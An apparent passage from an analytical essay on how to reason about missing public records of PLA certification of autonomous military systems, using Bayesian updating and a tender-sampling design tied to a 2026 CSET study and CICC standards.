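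The procurement requests in the 2026 CSET study are also "no longer accessible online". Probasco and colleagues do not say when or why the requests became inaccessible, so the cause may be a deliberate restriction or routine removal. They also do not cite individual requests because the documents are sensitive, so other researchers must contact the team to check a quotation.

### What missing records can and cannot show

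Failing to find a certificate is strong evidence that a system was not certified only if certificates usually become public. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the PLA has formally appraised a certain drone. Finding no ruling would lower that chance to about 9 percent if the PLA published 90 percent of its rulings, but only to 49.5 percent if it published 2 percent.

The PLA seldom publishes rulings even on ordinary equipment, so the lack of published rulings on autonomous systems is little evidence that it hasn't certified any. It also gives outsiders no reason to assume that any secret tests were thorough. An appraisal board could have run 2,995 trials or three without leaving any public record.

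Researchers could learn more from missing references in tenders, because a buyer has to tell suppliers which standards to follow. If they randomly sampled 59 public tenders for testing intelligent equipment and none cited a CICC standard, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of such tenders did. The result would not cover secret contracts. Researchers could not use CSET's collection for this, because it ends in December 2024 and CICC issued its testing and scoring standards in September 2025.
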